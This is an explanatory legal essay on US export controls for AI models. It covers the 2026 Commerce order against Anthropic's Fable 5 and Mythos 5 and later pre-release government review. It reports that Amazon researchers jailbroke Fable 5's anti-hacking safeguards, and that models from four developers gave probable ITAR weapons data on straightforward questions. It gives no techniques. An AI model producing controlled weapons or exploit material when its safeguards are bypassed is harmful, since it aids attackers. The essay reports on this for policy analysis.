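Congress expected some technologies to be too new for the list. Section 4817 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies*, requires the president to run a standing process in which several departments identify those essential to national security. The departments have to consider how controls would affect a technology's development in the United States and whether they would limit its spread abroad. The process must also include public notice and comment.

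Commerce then sets controls on the identified technology. The statute allows interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export", and an is-informed letter fits that description. Read literally, though, the power applies only to technology that the interagency process has already identified, and that process includes public comments. An official could reply that interim controls are of little use if Commerce has to collect comments before imposing them. A middle reading would let the comments come later but still require the departments to identify the technology first. Under either the literal or the middle reading, Commerce would have trouble defending a letter about a technology that the process had never considered.

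BIS can also control items temporarily under the 0Y521 series while it works out a permanent entry. The Y stands for the type of item, so software goes into 0D521 and technology into 0E521. In January 2020 BIS used 0D521 for software that trains neural networks to analyse satellite images. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could do something similar for AI models once it has identified the technical parameters that concern it. Unlike a letter, the entry would be public and would apply to every company whose model met the description.

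BIS can also rely on rules about who will use an item and for what. Under § 744.22(b) of the EAR, it can tell a company by letter that it needs a licence for particular exports because of an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China or Russia. The item does not need to be on the control list, so being EAR99 would not protect Heron. Commerce cited both this rule and section 4817 in June. But a letter under this rule can only require a licence for conduct that is already an export, reexport or transfer of an item subject to the EAR.

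### Posting the weights

If Heron's company posts the weights on a public website, anyone, including the Chinese army, can download them without anyone needing a licence. eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* excludes unclassified software or technology from the EAR once it has been made available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", and lists posting on a website open to the public as an example.

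Developers often attach conditions to open weights, and some conditions could affect whether the exclusion applies. A ban on military use limits what people do with the file but lets them pass it on, so the weights probably still count as published. A ban on sharing the file would restrict dissemination, which could take the weights outside the exclusion. The Harvard Law Review essay suggests that Anthropic could plausibly invoke the exclusion for models it had sold widely through an API. But it seems hard to call such a model published, because its customers receive answers and have no copy of the model to pass on.

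It is unclear whether posting weights online is itself an export. Weights on a private server are not yet published, so BIS could send a letter at that stage and argue that uploading them to a site foreigners can reach is an export of an unpublished item. Section 734.17 of the EAR is some evidence against this argument, because it specifically counts making encryption software available for download abroad as an export, unless the person posting it takes adequate precautions. BIS would hardly have needed that provision if every upload were already an export.

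The EAR's exclusion for published material has two exceptions. The first is encryption software, which can stay subject to the EAR after publication unless its source code is public and meets certain conditions. The second is files that a 3D printer or machine tool can use directly to make a gun. BIS created both exceptions by regulation, so it could try to add a third for model weights without a new statute. That would help only with weights that nobody had published yet, and a developer would certainly challenge it under the First Amendment.

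### Sending the weights to Canada

If the company instead emails Heron's weights to a laboratory in Toronto, it is exporting them, because it is transmitting an item out of the United States. Nobody in Toronto has to open the file. The company would also be exporting the weights if it copied them to its own servers in a Canadian data centre to give local customers faster answers. (It could keep a backup there without exporting anything if it encrypted the file to the required standard and gave no third party the key, but it could not run Heron from an encrypted backup.)

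The company probably would not need a licence, though. ECCN 4E091 has been removed, so the weights are most likely EAR99, and the company can send EAR99 items to Canada without a licence. If BIS sent the company a letter requiring a licence for exports to every country, it would need one even for Canada, a close ally.

The EAR would continue to apply to the weights in Canada. Sending them on to Germany would be a reexport, and giving them to a company in Vancouver would be an in-country transfer. Showing them to a Brazilian colleague in Toronto could be a deemed reexport, although the regulations exempt many regular employees. If the laboratory combined Heron with its own technology to produce a new model, the EAR would generally apply only if controlled American content made up more than 25% of the new model's value, or 10% for the most heavily sanctioned destinations. That share seems very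 hard to calculate for a set of weights.

### Letting a foreign engineer use them

Suppose an Indian engineer on a temporary visa joins the company in San Francisco. The EAR treat the release of technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, even if no file leaves the country. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports*, the rule does not apply to permanent residents or to people with protected status, such as refugees. Fundamental research is also exempt, but that exemption covers work whose results researchers ordinarily publish, so it is little help to a company that keeps its weights secret.

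A release happens when the engineer inspects something in a way that reveals technology or source code, or when a colleague explains that technology or code in conversation or in writing. When BIS adopted the current definition in 2016, it explained that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release and that potential access is not enough. If the engineer's account could open the folder with Heron's weights but the engineer never opens it, there may have been no release. The company needs authorisation to hand over a password if it knows that doing so will lead to a release that requires authorisation.

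The deemed export rule also leaves out object code, the form of a program that computers execute. This exception could matter a good deal for weights, because an engineer can use them to run Heron but learns almost nothing from reading the billions of numbers in the file. If weights count as object code, the company could let the engineer work with them in San Francisco without a licence, whatever list they were on, though emailing them to Bangalore would still be an export. BIS instead put weights in the technology group of the list in 2025, and the Harvard Law Review essay also considers access to weights probably a release of technology. But the withdrawal of ECCN 4E091 has removed the clearest official statement on the point.

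### Answering a foreign customer

A customer in Lyon who asks Heron a question receives only text. For years BIS told cloud companies that similar services were not exports.

BIS (2009), the earliest of three opinions, answered a company that asked about renting out computing capacity for storing data or running programs. BIS reasoned that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user" (quoted in BSA 2023, from a software trade association). If the customer used the rented computers to send controlled technology abroad, the customer was the exporter. Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) found this reasoning a little odd given normal export rules. But BIS applied it again in January 2011, concluding that a provider does not make a deemed export if its foreign network administrators see a customer's technology. According to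 Learn Export Compliance's *What Happens in the Cloud Stays in the Cloud*, providers do not have to police what customers do on their servers, but they are still responsible for what they actually know.

The opinion closest to Heron's case is BIS (2014), which covers online shops where customers use all of an application's features in the cloud without downloading it. BIS found no export of software there either. DeButts (2014), a lawyer, wrote that this opinion completed the guidance for companies that sell software as an online service. All three opinions were still on the BIS website in June 2026, when Mayer Brown said the industry widely relied on them.

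The best argument for treating Heron differently is distillation. If a rival can copy much of Heron's ability by collecting enough of its answers, the company may be giving away something close to the model itself. The Harvard Law Review essay responds with a comparison to object code. A skilled programmer can sometimes work backwards from object code to source code with time and effort, yet the EAR do not treat giving someone object code in the United States as a release of the source code. The comparison works well for an ordinary customer who asks an ordinary number of questions. It is weaker for a company that asks millions, though even that company never learns Heron's weights.

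BIS might also try to use a December 2024 provision on software keys. The provision requires the same authorisation for a key that lets someone use a piece of software as for the software itself, and an API key is a bit like such a key. But the provision concerns licence keys and seems to be written for cases where the software or hardware also goes abroad, whereas customers of an API never get the software.

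### Remote access to models and to chips

A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would amend ECRA to give BIS express power to regulate remote access to items subject to the EAR. According to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, the House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips that they cannot buy. Its wording could also cover access to a model if the model is an item subject to the EAR. The bill was still pending on 30 June 2026. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS does not already have this power. The inference is fair but not strong, because legislators sometimes propose a bill just to remove doubt about an existing power.

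BIS then dealt with rented chips without the bill, through a rule that took effect on 19 November. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to export advanced AI chips if the exporter knows that they will go into a data centre that supplies significant computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in China, Macau or another place under a US arms embargo. In its press release, BIS (2026) credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule.

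The threshold is a combined processing score of 12 million, in one data centre or across several linked ones, according to Morrison Foerster. Nvidia's H100 chip, released in 2022, scores roughly 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. A data centre that already has the chips and later starts selling this much access to a Chinese company also needs a licence, because the EAR treat a change in an item's use within a country as a transfer. Data centres that were already selling such access have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. It also adds a licence requirement for sending the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, but excludes companies based in the United States.

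BIS attached the condition to the chips, which cross a border or change their use abroad, so it did not have to decide that logging in to a distant computer is an export. It could not use the same method on Heron if Heron runs in Virginia, because neither the chips nor the weights leave the country. If the company ran Heron in Singapore and sold a very large volume of its answers to a Chinese firm, it would be less clear whether BIS could use this method, because the rule covers both direct and indirect access to computing power.

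### When the answer itself is controlled

Even if answering a question from abroad does not export Heron itself, the answer does leave the country. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that some answers are themselves controlled technology. The EAR defines technology by the content of the information, not by who or what produced it. The same is true of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which the State Department uses to control weapons and the technical data needed to design, build or operate them. A workable design for a missile guidance system would be equally useful to a foreign army whether an engineer or a chatbot produced it.

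The Law Reform Institute, which produced the article, tested whether current models can produce such material. Working with a specialist who had helped the State Department decide which items fall under the ITAR, it asked models from four leading American developers straightforward questions, without jailbreaks. Every model gave information that would probably count as ITAR technical data in at least one category of weapon. The institute did not build anything to check that the answers were right, and it has understandably not disclosed the categories, because that would help people repeat the exercise. The test shows that the problem exists, but not how common it is or how much an experienced weapons engineer would gain.

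One objection is that models learn largely from public material, and both sets of regulations exclude information that is already public. Just Security replies that a model can combine scattered facts into something nobody has published, and that an answer to one user is not a publication. The ITAR exclusion is also narrower than the EAR one, because it covers only information available through certain channels, such as bookshops and public libraries. Just Security's argument is convincing when a model produces a new design, but less so when it merely gathers published facts. A specialist would often have to examine the answer to tell which it is.

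It is also unclear who would be responsible for the export. The cloud opinions treat the customer as the exporter of whatever the customer sends, but a customer in Lyon who asks Heron for a radar design is the recipient. Just Security therefore concludes that the exporter is the company that built and runs the model. Civil liability for export violations does not depend on fault, so the company could be liable even if the user jailbroke Heron. The same reasoning would apply to every American company with a capable chatbot. When the article appeared, neither Commerce nor the State Department had issued authoritative guidance on the question.

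After the June order, Alan Rozenshtein raised the possibility that the government could rely on this theory, since it avoids the problem of release because the customer clearly receives the answer. The Harvard Law Review essay objects that the order named the models, not particular answers, and that answers Heron has not yet given are at most potential access to technology. The theory supports a duty to block certain answers better than it supports cutting off every foreign customer, since most of them will never ask for anything controlled.

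But blocking only the controlled answers would be very difficult. A specialist can need hours to classify one document, and whether an answer is legal also depends on the user's nationality and location. Sending the same information to a Canadian in Canada might need no licence, giving it to a South African in the United States might be a deemed export, and sending it to a Russian in Russia might be illegal. Heron cannot reliably tell these people apart, because users can lie about their nationality and hide their location. If the company blocked every subject that the EAR or ITAR touch, many questions about aerospace, electronics and advanced manufacturing would go unanswered, while foreign models still answered them. Just Security recommends that the agencies concentrate on the most sensitive subjects, consider what foreign models can already do, and accept that no filter will catch everything.

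The company has a better chance of controlling access among its own staff, who may use versions of Heron that are stronger than the public one and have fewer safeguards. Universities and defence contractors already use technology control plans, which combine screening, training, access limits and logs of who saw what. The company could adopt one for its engineers because it knows their identities and nationalities.

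## The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before letting any foreign national, anywhere in the world, use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5, which the company had released three days earlier. The United States had never before used export controls to cut off access to an AI model. Anthropic shut both models down for everyone that night, and Commerce withdrew the requirement 18 days later. No court ruled on whether the order was lawful, so the views on its legality come from lawyers, scholars and the parties.

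### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. The two share an underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners in Project Glasswing. People often confuse these models with Claude Mythos Preview, a different model that Anthropic gave to partners in April. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and the government had not objected.

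On Thursday evening, Amazon called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. According to an Anthropic source, the government phoned at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" that it did not explain. Anthropic kept both running. Commerce's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

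The order was an is-informed letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, which Bloomberg published four days later. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, a reposted news summary, lists its terms. Anthropic needed a licence to send either model out of the United States, move it between or within foreign countries, or release it to a foreign person inside the United States. It had to apply for individual licences through BIS's usual online system, and the requirement would last until BIS sent another letter. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* relays Bloomberg's report that the department threatened the company with prosecution.

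The order allowed Americans to keep using Fable 5. Permanent residents do not count as foreign persons, so a Chinese citizen with a green card could also have kept using it, but a Canadian engineer on a work visa could not. However, the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all customers. Its other models stayed available.

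The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. Rozenshtein pointed out that such a control could keep out some of the researchers the company needed to fix the problem. The European Commission warned that the controls "should not be discriminatory", and the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) notes reports that the sudden shutdown renewed other countries' efforts to depend less on American technology.

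### Two accounts of the jailbreak

David Sacks, who had been the White House's AI adviser, gave the administration's account on X the next day. Tom's Hardware reports his claim that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had broken through the guardrails that separate Fable from the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos. According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Sacks wrote that the administration had then acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the control once Anthropic patched the flaw. Rozenshtein quotes him as saying that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, a senior White House official told Politico that officials had begged the company for hours to cooperate and that export controls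 were a last resort.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the jailbreak as narrow. The company had seen a demonstration that found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which it said other public models could find without a jailbreak. The government had given it only verbal evidence. Anthropic also argued that no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, so applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new frontier releases. It objected to the lack of a clear and fair statutory process, but not to the government having a power to block unsafe models, which Amodei had called for in an essay that month.

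The two accounts agree that Amazon's researchers got past a safeguard and that Anthropic kept the models online after officials asked it to take them down. They disagree about how much the researchers obtained. Anthropic acknowledges in its later account, but not in its first, that in one case Fable 5 also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then gave the same task to other models, and every one it tried could produce the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

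That is good evidence that Amazon's report contained nothing that only Fable could do, but weaker evidence about what a determined attacker might have obtained with the same technique, which is presumably what worried the officials. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos, but this is the company's own assessment. It showed the report to Katie Moussouris, the security executive who later signed the open letter against the order. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report.

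Officials also gave different reasons for the order. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the first news report of the letter, an official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. Sacks said it had to stay locked down until Anthropic fixed the jailbreak. Anthropic could work on the jailbreak but had very little control over the security of the government's systems. An official also told Axios that other companies' models were not at Mythos's level, and that any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration. This explains why Commerce acted only against Anthropic, but it describes a general rule that nobody had written down.

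### How the models came back

Commerce relaxed the order on 26 June in a letter to Anthropic's chief compute officer, Tom Brown. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter's main terms. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex and their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. Anthropic described the organisations as American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place.

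There was a case for releasing Mythos 5 first, even though it had fewer safeguards, because the government knew who the organisations in the annex were but could not know who would use Fable 5. The treatment of Anthropic's staff is harder to explain. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model underneath, yet on a literal reading the company's foreign engineers could work with Mythos 5 again but not with Fable 5, whose safeguards needed repair.

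On 30 June Lutnick wrote to Brown again and withdrew the licence requirement for both models. Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reports that Lutnick relied on a new evaluation of the risk of diversion (the models reaching the wrong users) and on commitments from Anthropic. The company had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to cooperate with officials on protocols and standards for releasing its models, now and later, and to tell the government about malicious activity. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) quotes the letter's last paragraph, in which Commerce reserves the right to consider reimposing the requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments.

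Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July. It kept Mythos 5 limited to a set of American organisations while coordinating with the government on extending access to more partners, some of them foreign. The government therefore kept some influence over access to Mythos 5 even after lifting the formal control. Lutnick wrote on X that officials had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The word "approve" fits poorly with the president's executive order of 2 June, which had disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models.

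In its account of the return, Anthropic says it trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens for dangerous requests, and found that it blocked the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic promised designated government testers early access to future models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with the safeguards on those models. It also promised to report significant jailbreaks quickly, supply staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a voluntary industry standard. Some of this continued work it had been doing with the government for nearly two years.

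Commerce's list of commitments is shorter and vaguer, but it is the one Anthropic must honor to keep the models online. The law firm Spencer Fane points out that the specific terms are secret and that the letter sets no criteria for imposing a new control and provides for no notice, hearing or appeal. The firm is not neutral, since it represented a customer that sued over the order, but the letter's quoted wording does leave Commerce wide discretion.

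Anthropic says that researchers at the Commerce Department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old safeguards, which protected Fable 5 on 12 June, and the new ones, and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This is awkward for Commerce, but strong safeguards can still have one serious flaw, and the description comes from Anthropic, not CAISI.

The two sides also had no common measure of how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic is now drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would rate a jailbreak on four criteria: how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work is needed to turn it into a real attack, and how easily other people could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's discovery would score low on the first because weaker models gave the same results. Had the scale existed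 on 12 June, officials could have disputed that score with their own evidence. The obvious weakness is that the scale will be used to judge the models of the companies drafting it.

### The two legal grounds

Lutnick cited 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1) and § 744.22(b) of the EAR. Neither fits easily with an order that covered every foreign person, every purpose, and customers who only sent questions to a server.

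Section 744.22(b) requires BIS to find an unacceptable risk involving military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual basis for such a finding. But the firm knows of no precedent for using the rule to require a licence for every foreign person regardless of country or purpose. Harvard Law Review adds that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve.

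The government could answer that the rule also covers diversion. For example, an intelligence officer in Beijing can pretend to be a customer in Lyon, and Anthropic would struggle to tell the difference. That is a reasonable worry about anonymous customers, but it does not justify barring a Canadian engineer whom Anthropic employs and can identify. And if the chance of diversion is enough to justify controlling exports to every country, it is hard to see why the rule lists particular ones. Anthropic was already blocking foreign adversaries on its own, according to Axios, though a determined one might have got through.

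Section 4817 has no such list of countries, but read literally, it allows interim controls only on technology that several departments have already identified. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told Congress that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, because is-informed letters, unlike export licences, do not require sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. That may well be true of is-informed letters in general, but it does not explain how Commerce met the separate requirement in section 4817 to identify the technology.

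Section 4817 could support a worldwide control, but only after a process that Commerce apparently skipped. Section 744.22(b) does not require that process, but it concerns military intelligence in particular countries.

Mayer Brown also points out that the models would count as technology under ECRA only if they were necessary for some item, and that the letter did not identify one. As far as the firm knows, Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

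Both provisions also apply only to exports, reexports and transfers. In Mayer Brown's reading, the letter treats API access as a release of the model, contrary to BIS's three opinions on cloud services. The Harvard Law Review essay calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat a question and its answer as a release of the model's technology.

If the essay is right, Anthropic might have been able to read the letter narrowly, keeping the weights away from its foreign staff while still serving customers, on the grounds that answering their questions exported nothing. But officials had spent the day telling the company that they wanted the models offline, and misreading the letter could have led to criminal charges. Few companies would take that risk to defend an interpretation of the word "release". Commerce could therefore get the models shut down without first showing that it had the power to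 order the shutdown.

### The best case for the order

Commerce did not publish a legal defence when it acted, so commentators had to work out what it might argue. The simplest argument is that an official who believes anyone can use a public model to produce attack tools cannot wait months for a new regulation. The company had also declined to pause. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) suggests that private, one-off orders may be Commerce's only option unless the government is willing to consider broader AI safety rules.

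Urgency explains why Commerce acted so fast, but it doesn't explain as well why the order covered every foreign person. The urgency argument also weakened once the models were offline, because officials then had time to narrow the order, and two weeks passed before the first exemption. Anthropic says it had worked with the government on testing Fable's safeguards before launch, so officials would already have known something about them.

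The government could also cite distillation as a reason for the order. If the allegation that US agencies made against Moonshot in September is true, foreign access to Fable did help a Chinese competitor. But distilling a model does not require a jailbreak, so a classifier that blocks one jailbreak does little to prevent it. Commerce still lifted the control after Anthropic built the classifier and made its commitments, so distillation does not seem to have been the main reason for the order.

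Rozenshtein's theory that some answers may be controlled technology fits the events better. If Anthropic's filters could not reliably block those answers, Commerce could defend a ban on all foreign access as a precaution until they did. This would explain why the jailbreak matters under export law and why a repair could end the ban. But the theory depends entirely on whether the filters worked, which the two sides dispute. Anthropic's tests weaken the government's case, because a foreign attacker could have got the results in Amazon's report from Kimi K2.7.

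None of these arguments explains very well why Commerce singled out one company. Just Security notes speculation that Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Pentagon contributed to the decision, and suggests that Commerce could end the speculation by publishing its reasons. Administration officials say that Mythos was simply more capable than its rivals, and the outside measurements of Mythos Preview make that plausible.

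### A lawsuit that ended without a ruling

On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a litigation-technology start-up and Anthropic customer, sued in the federal district court in Washington, asking it to cancel the order and forbid the government to enforce it. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion argued in *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States* that Commerce had exceeded its powers under ECRA and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the statute behind most US sanctions. Legion disputed that using a model through the cloud is a release of it. It also argued that Fable and its answers are "informational materials", which IEEPA protects from control. That argument would have mattered mainly if the government had invoked IEEPA as an alternative, because Lutnick's letter relied on ECRA, which has no such protection.

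Legion first had to show that it could sue, because the letter bound Anthropic and not its customers. A plaintiff in federal court needs an injury of its own that the defendant caused and that a ruling would remedy. Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and had built its platform around the model. The government could have replied that Commerce restricted only foreign nationals and that Anthropic chose to cut off everyone else, but this reply would have been rather weak because Anthropic had no other quick way to comply. Legion also had employees in Canada, and any who were foreign nationals would have lost access even if Anthropic had been able to sort its users perfectly by nationality.

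Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* records that Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, so the court never had to decide any of this. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI services "without warning, without evidence, and without process". To get an answer, a customer will probably have to wait for another order and sue before Commerce withdraws it. Anthropic had the most obvious right to challenge the letter, but it negotiated instead and had its models back in less than three weeks, when a lawsuit could easily have taken longer.

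### Questions from Congress

On 18 June, before Legion sued, four members of Congress sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions about the order (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, 2026). They were Democrats Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu and Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin. They asked whether Commerce had followed the process in section 4817 and, if not, what entitled it to bypass that process. They also asked for the factual basis for the finding about military intelligence and the technical evaluations behind it. Other questions were whether other models had the same abilities, whether officials had given Anthropic the facts and a chance to fix the problem, and what it would take to lift the control. They requested answers by 26 June, and Lutnick partly relaxed the order that day.

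Kessler answered some of these questions at a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, asked about a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House before Commerce acted. Kessler would not confirm or deny the report. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When Jayapal asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said this work belonged elsewhere in Commerce and named CAISI. Baran's account partly supports Kessler, since it mentions concerns from National Security Agency reviewers as well as from Amazon. But Kessler did not say what the evaluation had found, and Anthropic says that CAISI thought highly of the safeguards.

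Kessler also described the restrictions as a step towards objective standards for reviewing frontier models across the government (Swift, 2026, *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*). Ami Bera, another Democrat, asked whether the government could make the next company cooperate with a voluntary system. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the route in the June executive order. He was saying fairly openly that Commerce would use export controls to back up a scheme that companies are formally free to ignore. He was also assuming that the June letter was lawful.

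The committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, complained that private letters to individual companies were replacing rules that apply to everyone. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine BIS's policies before paying for more enforcement. The agency was asking to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. Kessler said he did not think more regulation meant more national security. That view is common in the administration, but it seems inconsistent with an order that took two models off the market.

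The nonpartisan Congressional Research Service published its report on the government's disputes with Anthropic on 31 July. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, the report gave lawmakers three broad options without recommending one: more oversight, new legislation, or waiting for the courts. The October update also raises the question of how restrictions on particular models affect the reliability of AI companies' revenue, and quotes a concern that the opaque way in which Commerce reversed the order "will not lend itself well to a stable, investable, trustworthy industry". Waiting for the courts would make sense for the Pentagon's separate measures against Anthropic, which the company is challenging, but it would not settle whether Commerce can use export controls this way, because Legion has dropped its case.

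## Government review before release under Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, invites developers to show their strongest models to the government before releasing them, but they may decline. This was a gentler way to deal with models like Fable 5 than the letter Commerce sent Anthropic ten days later. Over the next few months, officials asked OpenAI to hold back a new model, approved the customers who could use it early, and finished a set of review rules that they did not publish. Critics say this amounts to licensing, which the White House denies.

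### What the order sets up

Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security departments 60 days to build a classified benchmark of hacking ability and a voluntary framework for reviewing the models that score highly on it. The Defense Department, which the order calls by its newer name, the Department of War, acts through the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic intelligence agency. After consulting other officials, the NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

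The threshold is classified, and officials share assessments with developers "as appropriate". The threshold concerns only cyber capabilities, so it would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking.

Suppose the company that built Heron, the hypothetical model from earlier sections, wants to take part. During development, it can ask the government whether Heron is likely to be covered. If so, it can give officials access for up to 30 days, on agreed terms for confidentiality, security and intellectual property. It then releases Heron to "trusted partners", whom the company and the government select together. The order does not define "trusted partner", but it states that early access is meant to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure. Another section of the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities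 as organisations that might need such models.

The 30-day review comes before release to the partners, though news reports often describe it as coming before public release. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order sets no limit on the partner stage. If Heron's company hands the model over on 1 March, partners could have it by the end of the month, and the public might get it a week later or never. Officials reportedly cut the planned review from 90 days to 30 to satisfy the industry, but the shorter review helps a company less if it then has to wait indefinitely to sell to everyone else.

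The White House relies on the disclaimer in Section 3(c), under which nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. The order also cites no particular statute, and Just Security argues that without one, the courts would quickly block any attempt to make the review compulsory.

But the disclaimer only stops officials from using section 3 as their authority for licensing. Section 5 preserves whatever powers agencies already have under other laws, so Commerce could send its June letter without violating the order. Heron's company could not sue to enforce the disclaimer, because under section 5 the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government.

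The order binds the agencies it addresses. They had to build the benchmark and the framework, and the cybersecurity agency CISA had to issue binding directives on defending civilian federal systems. But Heron's company could ignore the whole process without breaking any law. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that this voluntary approach could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, and that 30 days may be too short to find the risks. It also notes that collecting sensitive details about many models in federal systems would create an attractive target for hackers.

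### The staged release of GPT-5.6

Officials began reviewing a model before they had a framework for reviews. In late June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners that the government had approved. These offices, the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the Office of the National Cyber Director, advise the president and do not regulate companies. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. According to a source, Lutnick wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of the government had "tested and approved" the model.

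OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it began a limited preview. Accounts differ on the government's role in choosing the first users. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) describes them as trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which suggests that OpenAI only told officials who they were. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports OpenAI as saying that the government had to clear customers first. In WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, executives say that the company sent the government a list and got feedback on it, but that they could not share details of how the White House approved the names.

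The source who spoke to Axios said that officials had stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities. OpenAI's tests partly support this. On one benchmark of exploit writing, Sol, the strongest version, was competitive with Claude Mythos Preview while producing about a third as much text. But Sol did not write a complete exploit for Chromium or Firefox on its own in OpenAI's tests. OpenAI considered it better at finding and repairing flaws than at carrying out whole attacks.

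The preview lasted 13 days. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, tested the model further, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given the company a "green light", and OpenAI released the model to the public two days later. A White House official said that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases rest entirely with the companies. However, Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had received a green light from government leaders.

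The official was correct that no law required permission, but the rest of the statement is difficult to take at face value. Altman had written on X that OpenAI changed its plans for an open launch at the government's request. A company that delays a product because officials ask, and releases it after they signal that they are satisfied, has in practice waited for their approval.

OpenAI also said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users and defenders. It described the preview as a short-term step and the best route to a wider release. The 13-day delay probably did most customers little harm. The objection is to future reviews, in which officials might take much longer or never say what would satisfy them.

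### Who chooses the early users

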